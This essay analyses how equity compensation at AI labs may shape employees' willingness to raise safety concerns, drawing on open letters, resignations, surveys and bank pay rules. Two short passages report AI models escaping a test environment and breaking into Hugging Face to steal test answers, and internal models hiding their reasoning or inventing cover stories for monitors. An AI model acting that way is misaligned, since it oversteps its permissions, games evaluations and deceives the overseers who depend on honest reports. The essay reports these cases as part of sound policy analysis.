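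Employees risked little by threatening to leave, because Microsoft had promised to hire anyone who followed Altman, but few seem to have wanted to work there. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which retells reporting by Business Insider, describes staff who disliked Microsoft's culture and feared losing the payout from their shares.

The letter accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company", and many people probably signed it sincerely. The board hadn't clearly explained the dismissal, so employees couldn't tell whether safety was the reason. Someone worried about AI could also have thought that an OpenAI without staff would help no one. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman, also signed.

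Employees could have signed the letter because they wanted their payout, trusted Altman with the mission, or didn't want to be among the last 23 holdouts. The letter is therefore poor evidence that money had overridden anyone's concern for safety, though critics of OpenAI sometimes read it that way. It shows how fast a lab's staff can act together when their financial interests and loyalties favor the same action.

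### Resignations in 2025 and early 2026

In January 2025 Steven Adler announced that he had left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years, during which he had led safety research for product launches. He called the race to build human-level AI "a very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He argued that even a lab that wanted to be responsible would feel pushed to speed up, because others could cut corners to catch up.

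Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". He gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes him saying his team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week.

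The timing suggests that money may have made these exits easier. A standard four-year grant would have fully vested by the time Adler left. Five days before Sharma resigned, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic was arranging for some employees to sell shares. Former employees who had worked there for at least a year could also sell, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. But labs arrange such sales fairly often, so a resignation near one may be a coincidence.

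Neither man wrote that his colleagues had stopped caring about safety. Sharma complains that people with the right values can't act on them, which sounds more like displacement than crowding out. Resignation letters are a biased sample, though, because a researcher who has lost interest in safety has no reason to write one.

News coverage filters the sample again. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the audiences for several such posts. Sharma's got about a million views, Jan Leike's 6.1 million and Jacob Coxon's over 100 million, although Leike was far more senior than Coxon and said much the same thing. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to timing, since the public had turned against data centres by September 2026. A count of famous warnings would therefore show a surge in 2026 even if researchers had been resigning over safety at a steady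 rate.

### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to steal the answers to a test. A week later, on 28 July, employees of several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on the rules and technology that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

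The statement the AI workers signed does not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted a pause to be possible later but did not want one now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Signatures grew from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 by 2 August. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a count by employer from the first evening, with workforce sizes taken from LinkedIn.

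| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These percentages are rough. Google's signatories include people outside DeepMind, so DeepMind's share is probably lower than 1.9%. Anthropic's share would rise to 11.5% using Revelio Labs' estimate of 4,747 employees. The employee counts also include sales and office staff, and senior researchers seem to have signed at much higher rates than everyone else.

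People could sign the letter anonymously, with only their employer's name shown. In a copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatories did so, or nearly a quarter. That is a surprisingly large share for a letter that Dario Amodei signed and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. Some may have feared for their careers, and others may have wanted to avoid online abuse.

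Anthropic's employees signed the letter at five times the rate of Google's, less than four months before a listing that would make thousands of them rich. If a large stake in an AI company simply kept people quiet, Google's employees should have signed at the higher rate, because the value of their shares depends mostly on advertising. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of money, because Anthropic has always recruited people who worry about AI and its chief executive's name was on the letter.

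On its first day, 4% of staff across these three companies signed the 2026 letter, compared with the 97% of OpenAI staff who signed the 2023 letter. This difference does not show that lab employees will fight for a payout but not for safety. The 2023 letter threatened that its signatories would quit, which was credible only if nearly everyone signed, and it circulated in a company of 770 people that was close to collapse. The 2026 letter contained no threat. Still, nobody has organised a threat to quit over safety on anything like the scale of 2023.

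### What a signature cost

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) took its headline from a standard problem in game theory, which also explains why people gave up little by signing this letter. Suppose two labs are each worth $100 billion while both race. If both slow down, they spend less and have fewer accidents, and each is worth $110 billion. If only one slows down, its value drops to $60 billion and its rival's rises to $130 billion.

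In an invented example, two labs are each worth 100 if both race and 110 if both slow down. If only one slows down, it is worth 60 and the other is worth 130. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would gain from a rule that made them slow down together. If both are racing, a researcher with $5 million in shares would lose $2 million if her own lab slowed down alone, and gain $500,000 if a rule bound both. She could therefore sign a letter asking for the rule for financial reasons, without caring about safety.

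Even an employee who signed a letter asking her own lab to slow down would lose little money through the share price, because one signature among a thousand is unlikely to decide anything. The larger risk is that her managers and colleagues would resent being asked to give up money while their rivals carry on. The July letter avoided this risk because the people who run Anthropic agreed with it.

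Some critics say the labs' warnings are a sales pitch. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, summarise the charge that the companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite rules that favour incumbents. They also report that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened over months of conversations. Private conversations are better evidence of fear than a public letter, although a reporter has to trust that the tone is sincere.

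The wording also lets people sign for different reasons, so a signature is weak evidence of how much risk someone sees. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote beside his name that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, another signer from Anthropic, called the industry's goal "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

Seventy of the signatories left comments, which are more informative than the total. Several describe commercial pressure at first hand. Hadfield wrote that the pace "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". Swante Scholz of Google came closest to criticising an employer, worrying that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Most of the others blamed the race in general,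 and Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does."

In an open letter in early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees asked for limits on military AI while both companies were reportedly negotiating to take on a government arrangement that Anthropic had refused, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The employees were asking their own companies to forgo business. They also wanted rival companies to accept the same limits, and wrote that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The letter concerned the ethics of weapons and surveillance more than accidents, so it is only indirect evidence about safety motivation.

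### Two dozen unnamed sources

On 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's listing, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The report draws on more than two dozen sources, who said the models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

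Employees and researchers told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

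At the time, Anthropic's employees could sell no more than a tenth of their stock. This message was awkward for people with most of their wealth tied up in the company, because a model it can't release earns nothing from customers. They believed their companies' AI was immensely powerful but did not believe it was under control, which is evidence against bias in their judgement.

They also spoke anonymously, and their complaint was much more specific than anything in the July letter. This is what one would expect if people keep quiet in public about their own employer, but confidentiality agreements could also explain it. Employees normally sign agreements that cover unreleased products, whether or not they own shares.

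The report can't show how common these views are. Two dozen people are less than 0.2% of the two workforces, and some of the sources work elsewhere. People who are content with their employer also rarely contact journalists.

### What surveys of researchers leave out

A survey could reach people who neither sign letters nor talk to reporters. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers to ask what one thing worried them most about AI, and analysed 4,260 replies. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, while 11% named malicious use.

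The survey asked each person for a single worry, so the 3% includes only those who named extinction, not everyone who worries about it. The figure is also weak evidence about the leading labs, because about 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, fewer than one in twelve of those invited finished the survey, and the answers date from June and July 2024.

Researchers at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Either motivated reasoning or selection could explain this difference. But the industry also has a plain financial interest in whether companies should need explicit permission to train models on people's work, and 43% of industry researchers said they should, against 47% of academics. O'Donovan and colleagues found that this difference was not significant. The gap should have been wider if working for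 a company strongly biased people's opinions, although many of these firms may not train large models themselves.

Other surveys have similar gaps. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) collected forecasts from 2,778 published researchers, but its data are from autumn 2023. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) studied the causes of disagreement among 111 experts, too few to compare lab employees with different amounts of equity.

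*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic employees who responded to a company survey expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The main findings concern capabilities and jobs. Anthropic could also ask its employees how dangerous they think its models are and why they took the job, then compare the answers of people with large and small holdings, but none of these surveys set out to do that.

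### The record against the five mechanisms

| Mechanism | What it predicts | What people said or did |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the motive | Little concern where staff have the most equity | Anthropic's staff signed the 2026 letter at the highest rate |
| Biased judgement | Staff think their own lab's models are safer than outsiders do | Mills's sources think the opposite; researchers at firms more often say the public worries too much |
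| Silence | Specific criticism comes anonymously or after people leave | Named employees mostly blamed the race; unnamed ones blamed executives |
| Selection | Worried people leave and less worried people replace them | Adler and Sharma left; nobody has published their successors' views |
| Displacement | Staff complain of too little time and too much pressure | Perez, Hadfield and Sharma all did |

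Displacement fits the evidence best, and David Robinson's account of OpenAI's launches supports it. But it is also the easiest problem for employees to admit, because they can blame the schedule rather than themselves. Employees are unlikely to say in an open letter that they have stopped caring or that their shares have warped their judgement. The evidence in the first two rows comes mostly from people who are still worried, so it would look much the same even if a large part of the workforce had changed in these ways.

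### The missing study of vesting dates and share sales

A better test would follow all of a lab's researchers and check whether their behaviour changes after their shares vest or after they sell them, on dates fixed in advance. Vesting lets an employee keep her shares if she loses her job, and selling them also protects her from a fall in the price. If researchers speak up more after vesting, fear of dismissal was probably keeping them quiet. If they speak up more only after selling, concern about the share price is the more likely reason for their earlier silence.

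Vesting dates depend on when people joined, so in any month some employees have just passed one while their colleagues are still waiting. A researcher could estimate

voice = person + month + effect of time since vesting + chance

where voice is whether an employee raised a concern that month. The person term allows for the fact that some people always complain more than others. The month term allows for news, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, that sets everybody talking. What remains should show whether people become more outspoken when their shares vest. The first vesting date is the most useful, because it usually releases the largest block of shares.

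The end of Anthropic's lock-up is harder to use as a test. Most employees will become free to sell stock on the same days, and one of the largest releases follows an earnings report that could also affect their behavior. The best comparison would be between employees with a lot of vested stock and those with very little, who will read the same news but have less to sell.

Public criticism is too rare to be the main outcome. If 1% of leavers criticised their lab before a vesting date and 2% did afterwards, a study would need about 2,300 leavers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Written objections inside the company are probably more common. If 10% of employees raised one each quarter before vesting and 15% did afterwards, about 680 people in each group would be enough. The study should also record resignations, reasons given in exit interviews, and objections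 in release reviews. If objections dip just before a vesting date and spike just after it, with no change in the total, the shares delay criticism rather than suppress it.

The main confounder is that people choose when to leave. Suppose 20 researchers resign in the month before a vesting date and 100 in the month after. Those who leave before the date are likely to be the angriest, as Coxon may have been, so perhaps 4 of the 20 criticise the lab, compared with 10 of the 100. The share of leavers who criticise the lab falls from 20% to 10%, although the number of critics more than doubles. A study of leavers alone could suggest that vesting makes people less critical. Counting objections among everyone who reaches the date, including those who stay, largely avoids this problem.

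Outsiders could try a crude version of this study now, because Anthropic's February 2026 share sale was open only to people with at least a year's service, and most signers of the July letter gave their names. A researcher could look up when Anthropic's employees joined and check whether those who just qualified for the sale signed more often than those who just missed it. On Revelio's figures, the company was growing by roughly 150 people a month in early 2025, so about 300 people would fall within two months of the cut-off on each side. With groups that size and a typical signing rate of 10%, the study would probably miss any difference smaller than about eight percentage points.

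## Separating safety judgements from the share price

Labs can decide whether researchers lose money when they judge a model unsafe. In a short proposal published in 2024, Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, suggested that labs pay risk evaluators in cash instead of equity. He pointed out that roughly everyone at the labs whose job is to warn of danger would risk losing a huge sum by doing so.

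### Objections to cash

One commenter replied that a warning is more credible when it costs the speaker money. An evaluator without shares can't send that signal. The commenter called this the strongest objection they knew of, but still thought the labs as they are should pay evaluators in cash.

Objections from an evaluator who holds shares are more credible, but she might miss more dangerous models. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of every 100 models are dangerous. An evaluator with shares objects only when she is nearly certain, so she catches 8 of the 20 dangerous models and wrongly objects to 4 of the 80 safe ones. An evaluator paid in cash loses nothing by objecting, so she catches 16 dangerous models and wrongly objects to 16 safe ones.

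| Out of 100 models | Evaluator with shares | Evaluator paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 12 | 4 |
| False alarms | 4 | 16 |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 67% | 50% |
| Chance of danger after an all-clear | 14% | 6% |

The shareholder's warnings are more believable, but she misses three times as many dangerous models. Her all-clear is also weaker evidence of safety, and a lab needs an all-clear before it releases anything.

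The best arrangement may depend on the audience. In a later discussion, another commenter argued that outsiders can't easily tell what is good for a lab's business, and often suspect that talk of extinction is a sales pitch. Outsiders are more likely to trust someone with no stake, while colleagues might listen more to someone whose savings would suffer from a delay as much as theirs.

Separate pay could also mark evaluators as outsiders, and colleagues may feel less loyal to them and less willing to accept their costly decisions. A second commenter answered that a lab should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, so that its response doesn't depend on whether people like the evaluator. The first commenter agreed in principle but didn't expect labs to work that way, and thought such rules were hard to write. The objection to separate pay has probably grown stronger since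 2024. An evaluator whose advice lowered Anthropic's share price could now cost her colleagues billions of dollars between them, and they might resent it more if she lost nothing.

Cost is a weaker objection. One participant said a mid-level engineer or researcher at a large lab earns $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash would cost about $600 million a year for a thousand people. But evaluators are a small part of the staff, and replacing it for 200 of them would cost about $120 million. For comparison, Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion.

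Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Executives are among the people with the most influence over a release and usually own the most shares, so a rule that covered only the testing team would miss the largest conflicts. One commenter wanted no technical or strategy employee to hold shares in the profits. A narrow rule would also discourage some researchers from moving from building models to testing them, because they would have to give up one kind of pay for another.

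Scholl's proposal also doesn't specify what happens to the shares that evaluators already have. A lab that switched to cash tomorrow would change next year's grants, but an evaluator with $5 million in stock would still have it.

### Why Joe Carlsmith accepted shares

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He wrote at the time that AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in that. Scholl asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking equity in a job that might require him to call further training unsafe.

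Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He wrote that equity could bias his judgement and that, even if it didn't, what was best for a shareholder might not be best for the world. Refusing equity would solve much of the problem, though an employee may also keep quiet to protect a salary.

He nevertheless decided to accept the shares for the time being. He could give much of the money away, and he thought many people with his values should be glad that some Anthropic employees had accepted their shares. He also wanted security, the freedom to change careers or pay for his own projects, and the means to help his family. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He planned to reconsider as he learned more or as his role changed.

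That plan has a weakness, because someone who waits until she is influential may find her shares much harder to give up. Her conflict of interest grows with both the value of her shares and her influence over decisions, and Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026. She would also have to decide when the conflict has become too serious, and the conflict might bias that decision. A commitment made in advance, such as selling all her shares on joining a committee that approves releases, would be easier to keep.

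Another Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that he didn't notice his shares influencing him when he argued for commercially costly decisions. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and he accepted that outsiders had good reason to doubt him. The trainee doctors who thought drug promotion influenced only their colleagues were presumably sincere too. But he thought his friends, his status and his wish to stay on the inside biased him far more than his equity did. The lawsuit experiments, in which being given a side was enough to bias students, suggest he could be right. If so, paying staff in cash instead of shares would remove only a small part of the problem.

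Carlsmith was also unsure which general policy would be best. A lab could pay its safety staff in cash instead of equity and keep their total pay level with everyone else's. If the lab left its pay policy unchanged and peers pressed safety researchers to refuse equity, those researchers would take a very large pay cut. Some able researchers who care about both safety and money would then work on capabilities instead.

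### What banks have to do

Banks employ people to stop their colleagues from taking profitable risks, and European law regulates how banks pay them. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank (2021), explains that such rules exist because badly designed pay can distort incentives and so endanger financial stability.

The European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013) requires banks to have a risk management function that is independent of the operating business. Its head can report directly to the board members who supervise management, and the bank can't remove the head without those members' approval. Article 92 requires banks to pay control staff for meeting their own objectives, "independent of the performance of the business areas they control". The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Control Functions* rule for British banks has almost the same wording, but adds that the pay must be good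 enough to attract qualified and experienced people, which would rule out the pay cut that worried Carlsmith.

An AI lab that copied the rule's wording exactly would achieve little. The rule separates a risk officer's pay from the profits of the trading desk she oversees, but it doesn't stop her from owning the bank's shares. A large bank has dozens of businesses, so a cautious decision about one desk will hardly move its share price. At a lab that sells little besides AI models, the business area an evaluator oversees is more or less the whole company, so she would need pay that doesn't depend on the company's performance at all.

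British rules are more helpful for deciding whom to cover. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration* rules also cover "material risk takers", and identify many of them by their powers instead of their job titles. For example, at many banks the term includes anyone who can approve or veto a loan above a certain size, and anyone who votes on a committee that can. A lab could similarly cover everyone who can approve, block or vote on a training run or a release, which would be a short list that includes the chief executive.

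Banks must also hold back part of these employees' bonuses. Under the British rules in force since October 2025, they defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of anything above that, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators finalise rules on remuneration reforms*. On a bonus of £1 million, that comes to £468,000. A bank can cancel deferred pay before the employee receives it (malus) or demand back money it has already paid (clawback). The clawback rules adopted in 2015 reached back seven years, or ten if a regulator's proceedings were still under way, according to CMS Law-Now (2015).

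Bankers could escape these penalties by changing jobs. A banker who left forfeited her deferred bonus, but her new employer often replaced it with an award that her old bank could not reduce. HSF Kramer's *UK PRA crack down on buy out awards* (2016) describes the rules that Britain introduced in response, which apply to replacement awards agreed since January 2017. The old bank can now notify the new one that the award should be reduced. AI labs compete at least as hard for staff, so if one lab acted alone, its employees could escape its penalties just as easily.

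Deferring bonuses suits lending because bad loans usually become apparent within a few years. An AI model might do its worst damage much later, or do so much damage that recovering a bonus would make little difference. Deferring pay in shares can also worsen an evaluator's conflict of interest, because her pay depends on the share price for longer. A lab that wants to be able to claw back pay should therefore defer cash instead of shares.

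There is some evidence that pay affects how bankers judge risk. In an experiment with loan officers in India, published in 2015, Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper found that officers under permissive incentive schemes rated the same loans as less risky than officers paid for lending well did. Paying for good lending made officers screen applications more carefully, but delaying the payment weakened this effect. In 2013 Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli reported that American banks with stronger and more independent risk management before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it. However, those banks may have hired strong risk officers because they were already cautious. Neither study tested the European rules.

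Anthropic already applies a stricter principle at the top. In its filing, it describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of "financially disinterested trustees" who can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. But the trustees don't judge test results, and the employees who do have no comparable independence from the share price.

### Giving the shares away

Many Anthropic employees intend to donate their shares, and the company encourages them to. Canelakes reports from plan documents filed with the prospectus that about half the staff take part in the company's donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees. Employees have said the match is limited to half of an early employee's equity and a quarter of a later employee's. TechCrunch estimated employees' pledges at about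 $23 billion and the company's match at about $53 billion, which implies that roughly two-thirds of the pledged money came from employees matched three to one.

A pledge changes who benefits from a high share price, but the benefit still depends on the price. Suppose the researcher with $5 million in shares joined early and pledges half of them. She keeps $2.5 million, and with the match her charities will receive $10 million. Let g be the value she places on a dollar for charity compared with a dollar for herself. The share price now matters to her as much as if she personally owned

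$2.5 million + g × $10 million

of stock. This is more than her original $5 million whenever g is above 0.25. But each dollar she pledges sends $4 to charity, so the pledge is only worth making, on her own values, if g is above 0.25. The same thing happens on the newer terms, where both thresholds are 0.5. If she pledges because she thinks the charity can use the money better than she can, she ends up caring more about the share price than before.

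The calculation ignores tax and assumes that her last million is worth as much to her as her first. She may also have pledged out of duty, or to show what kind of person she is, as the blood donors in Gothenburg seemed to do when they gave their payment to a cancer charity. A pledge can be good evidence of a researcher's motives and still leave her with a reason to want a high share price. It even gives her a more respectable reason, since she can tell herself that a delay would take money from people in need.

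The founders' pledges are much larger and less certain. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement in its prospectus that its seven founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy. The Associated Press valued the commitment at $112 billion at the listing price. But the prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

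By Lichtenberg's count, each founder has about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. If a release delay lowered the price by 4%, each founder's stake would lose about $800 million in value. A founder who was certain to keep the pledge would still personally lose about $160 million.

Founders could greatly reduce this without losing control. Together they hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, through a special share. Sataua notes that each founder can keep a say in how those votes are cast while retaining only 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. A founder who gave away the other 98% would have about $400 million in stock left and would lose $16 million in the same example.

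None of this can happen quickly, because the lock-up covers gifts as well as sales. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees must wait until spring 2027 to donate most of their shares. Some of the shares will then go into donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants later and have no annual payout requirement.

### Charities that need the share price to hold up

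Some of the money will probably go to organisations that study AI's dangers, test the labs' models or campaign for regulation. These organisations would then depend on the wealth of the company they are supposed to watch. Canelakes calculated that Anthropic-linked charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledges, lost $12 billion in value between the Thursday of the listing and the following Monday because the shares fell.

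Suppose a safety charity spends $10 million a year and gets 40% of that money from donors selling Anthropic shares. If a halt to training cut the share price in half, the charity would lose $2 million a year. It would have a financial reason to oppose the halt, or at least to campaign for something else.

The charity can protect itself from the share price by selling donated stock as soon as it arrives, but it can't protect itself as easily from its donors' preferences. People who work at Anthropic may sincerely prefer to fund research that helps labs build AI safely over campaigns to stop the labs. The research groups could then grow faster than the campaign groups, even if nobody tried to silence the campaigners. A critic made this argument in 2026 and predicted, as a test of it, that Anthropic money would exceed 40% of the funding for AI safety charities within five years and that groups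 recommending binding limits on the labs would grow more slowly than the rest.

Employees disagree, though, and some may fund their employer's harshest critics. Governments and older foundations also pay for work on AI safety, and could dilute Anthropic's influence if they spend enough. Donors who move their shares to a charity early no longer gain from a high share price, but the charity does for as long as it keeps the stock. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, transferred their early stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). They also back Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work.

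Anthropic's own charitable arm depends on the share price in two ways. The company has given its Public Benefit Fund 846.8 million shares, and its board may add another 2% of the company each time the value rises by 50% above a baseline. Canelakes puts the next trigger near $124.50 a share. A long pause in training could therefore reduce the value of the fund's existing holding and delay the next contribution.

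### Selling early and diversifying

An employee who sells her shares and keeps the money no longer needs the price to stay high, so early sale is one of the most direct remedies. It can also be expensive. Bloomberg Law reported a minimum valuation of $350 billion for Anthropic's February 2026 share sale, and the company listed nine months later at about $1.5 trillion. An employee who sold at $350 billion gave up roughly three-quarters of what her shares would have fetched at the listing. Selling might as easily have spared her a crash, but colleagues who saw her miss the gain will be slower to sell.

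Evaluators also see test results before investors do, so one who sold shares just after a model failed a test could be breaking insider trading law. American rules allow insiders to sell on a schedule they set in advance, when they have no inside information. A lab could require its evaluators to adopt such a schedule as soon as the lock-up permits, so that nobody has to guess why they sold.

An evaluator could put the proceeds into a fund that holds the whole stock market, so that a delay at her lab would barely affect her finances. She would still own a little of the lab through the fund, and an industry-wide halt would hurt many of the fund's other companies, such as chipmakers. Moving the money into shares of rival AI companies would be worse, because she might then gain when her own employer slowed down and lose when the whole industry did.

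Banks forbid employees to hedge their deferred pay with financial contracts that pay out if the bank's shares fall. Regulators want bankers to lose money if their loans go bad. An AI lab might instead want to let its safety evaluators hedge, because caution lowers the value of their shares at least as often as carelessness does.

### Disclosing the conflict

Disclosure is easier than any of these. A lab could list the evaluators' shareholdings beside their names in each safety report so that readers can take any bias into account.

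In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Students guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, after hearing a suggestion from an adviser who could examine it closely. Advisers who earned more if the student guessed accurately suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more if the student guessed high suggested about $20 when the student didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when the student did.

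Students discounted the advice once they knew about the conflict, but not enough. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, and they earned less money than students whose advisers had not disclosed the conflict. Cain and colleagues thought advisers exaggerated more after disclosure because they expected students to discount the advice and felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned. An evaluator who has declared her $5 million might likewise feel that she has dealt with her conflict and stop guarding against it.

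The students had to rely on one adviser and knew little about the jars of coins. A board or a regulator that learns an evaluator owns shares could ask someone without shares for a second opinion, which is much better than guessing how much to discount the first. Disclosure can also change what advisers do beforehand. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest did so more often when they would have to disclose it. So publishing shareholdings might work best at a lab that also lets its evaluators take cash instead of shares.

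### One researcher under each design

The table covers the researcher with $5 million in shares, of which $3 million has vested. It is based on the earlier assumptions of a one-in-ten chance of winning a delay and a 4% fall in the share price. Two further assumptions are that she is free to sell or donate her vested shares and that 2% of the market fund's money is in the lab.

| Design | Lab shares she keeps | Her expected loss from arguing for delay |
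|---|---|---|
| No change | $5 million | $20,000 |
| Future pay in cash, existing shares kept | $5 million | $20,000 |
| All shares replaced with cash | None | $0 |
| Shares deferred for longer, as at a bank | $5 million | $20,000 |
| Half the shares pledged, with a 3-to-1 match | $2.5 million | $10,000, plus $40,000 for her charities |
| Vested shares sold for cash | $2 million | $8,000 |
| Vested shares sold, money put in a market fund | $2 million | $8,240 |
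| Shareholding disclosed | $5 million | $20,000 |

Replacing all shares with cash works best, but selling just the vested shares achieves more than half as much and doesn't require the lab to change how it pays people. A lab with a limited budget should start with the senior evaluators whose signatures it needs, since they have the most to lose.

The table leaves out the risk of dismissal, which by the earlier estimate adds $100,000 to every row except the third. It adds the same amount to the third row if the lab replaces her unvested shares with cash that she forfeits by leaving early. She avoids that loss only if the lab pays her immediately or can't take the money away from someone who gave an honest warning.

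## Rewarding safety work and protecting dissent

An evaluator paid entirely in cash doesn't lose money if her objection to a release lowers the company's share price. But she gains nothing by objecting, and her manager can still fire her. Labs and governments could go further by rewarding safety work or protecting people who object.

### Bonuses tied to safety

A safety-linked bonus ties part of someone's pay to a measure of safety, such as accidents avoided or tests completed. In the earlier two-task example, a bonus of 15 for capability work cut the researcher's safety checks from twenty hours a week to ten. An equal bonus for the checks would raise them to thirty, but good checks are hard to measure, and real companies have the same difficulty with their safety targets.

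Shira Cohen and colleagues reported in 2023 that 38% of the firms in their international sample tied executives' pay to environmental, social or governance targets in 2021, up from 1% in 2011. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor studied large American companies and found that emissions fell and green innovation rose after boards adopted such targets. The boards may already have been planning to cut emissions. Emissions are also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model.

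After a US government review criticised its security culture in 2024, Microsoft announced that cybersecurity would decide a third of the individual-performance part of its senior executives' bonuses. Boeing made safety and quality 60% of the bonus score in its commercial aircraft business the same year, after a panel blew off one of its aircraft in flight. There seems to be no published evaluation of either change.

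Bonuses of this kind can discourage people from reporting accidents. Transocean, the drilling company that owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010, even though the rig exploded that year and killed eleven people. The company called it the "best year in safety performance in our company's history". The bonus formula used accident rates across the whole company, so one catastrophe barely affected the result.

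People at some companies hide safety problems, although nobody at Transocean had to. A 1999 study by Glenn Pransky and colleagues looked at workers in repetitive industrial jobs. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, although 30% said they had lost work time or needed lighter duties because of one. The researchers found that managers' goal of zero reported injuries made reporting harder.

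Suppose an AI lab has ten safety incidents a year and its staff report eight of them. The lab then offers everyone a bonus for a low incident count, and reports fall to four.

| | Actual incidents | Share reported | Incidents on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| After, if the bonus made the lab safer | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| After, if the bonus only discouraged reports | 10 | 40% | 4 |

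Managers see only the last column. The bonus could therefore appear to work while making people less likely to report problems, especially if one person's report costs the whole team the money.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for reporting mistakes in American aviation, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots aren't paid to report, but the waiver gives them a good reason not to hide their mistakes. A lab could do the same at little expense by promising not to punish people who promptly report their own errors.

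Paying for the number of problems found would encourage trivial reports, and paying for completed tests would encourage careless testing. It might be better to base pay on the judgement of outside reviewers who read a random sample of the tests without knowing how the results affected a launch. This is slow and costs money, but it rewards the quality of the work.

A safety bonus can also lead people to treat a duty as something they can pay to skip, as the fine for late pick-ups may have done at the day-care centres in Haifa. Suppose a product manager will get $20,000 for meeting her safety target and $200,000 for launching on time. If she can't do both, she will probably launch, and she may feel that giving up the $20,000 makes up for missing the target. A lab can avoid this by keeping essential tests out of the bonus scheme and requiring them for every launch. Any bonus would then be for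 safety work beyond that minimum.

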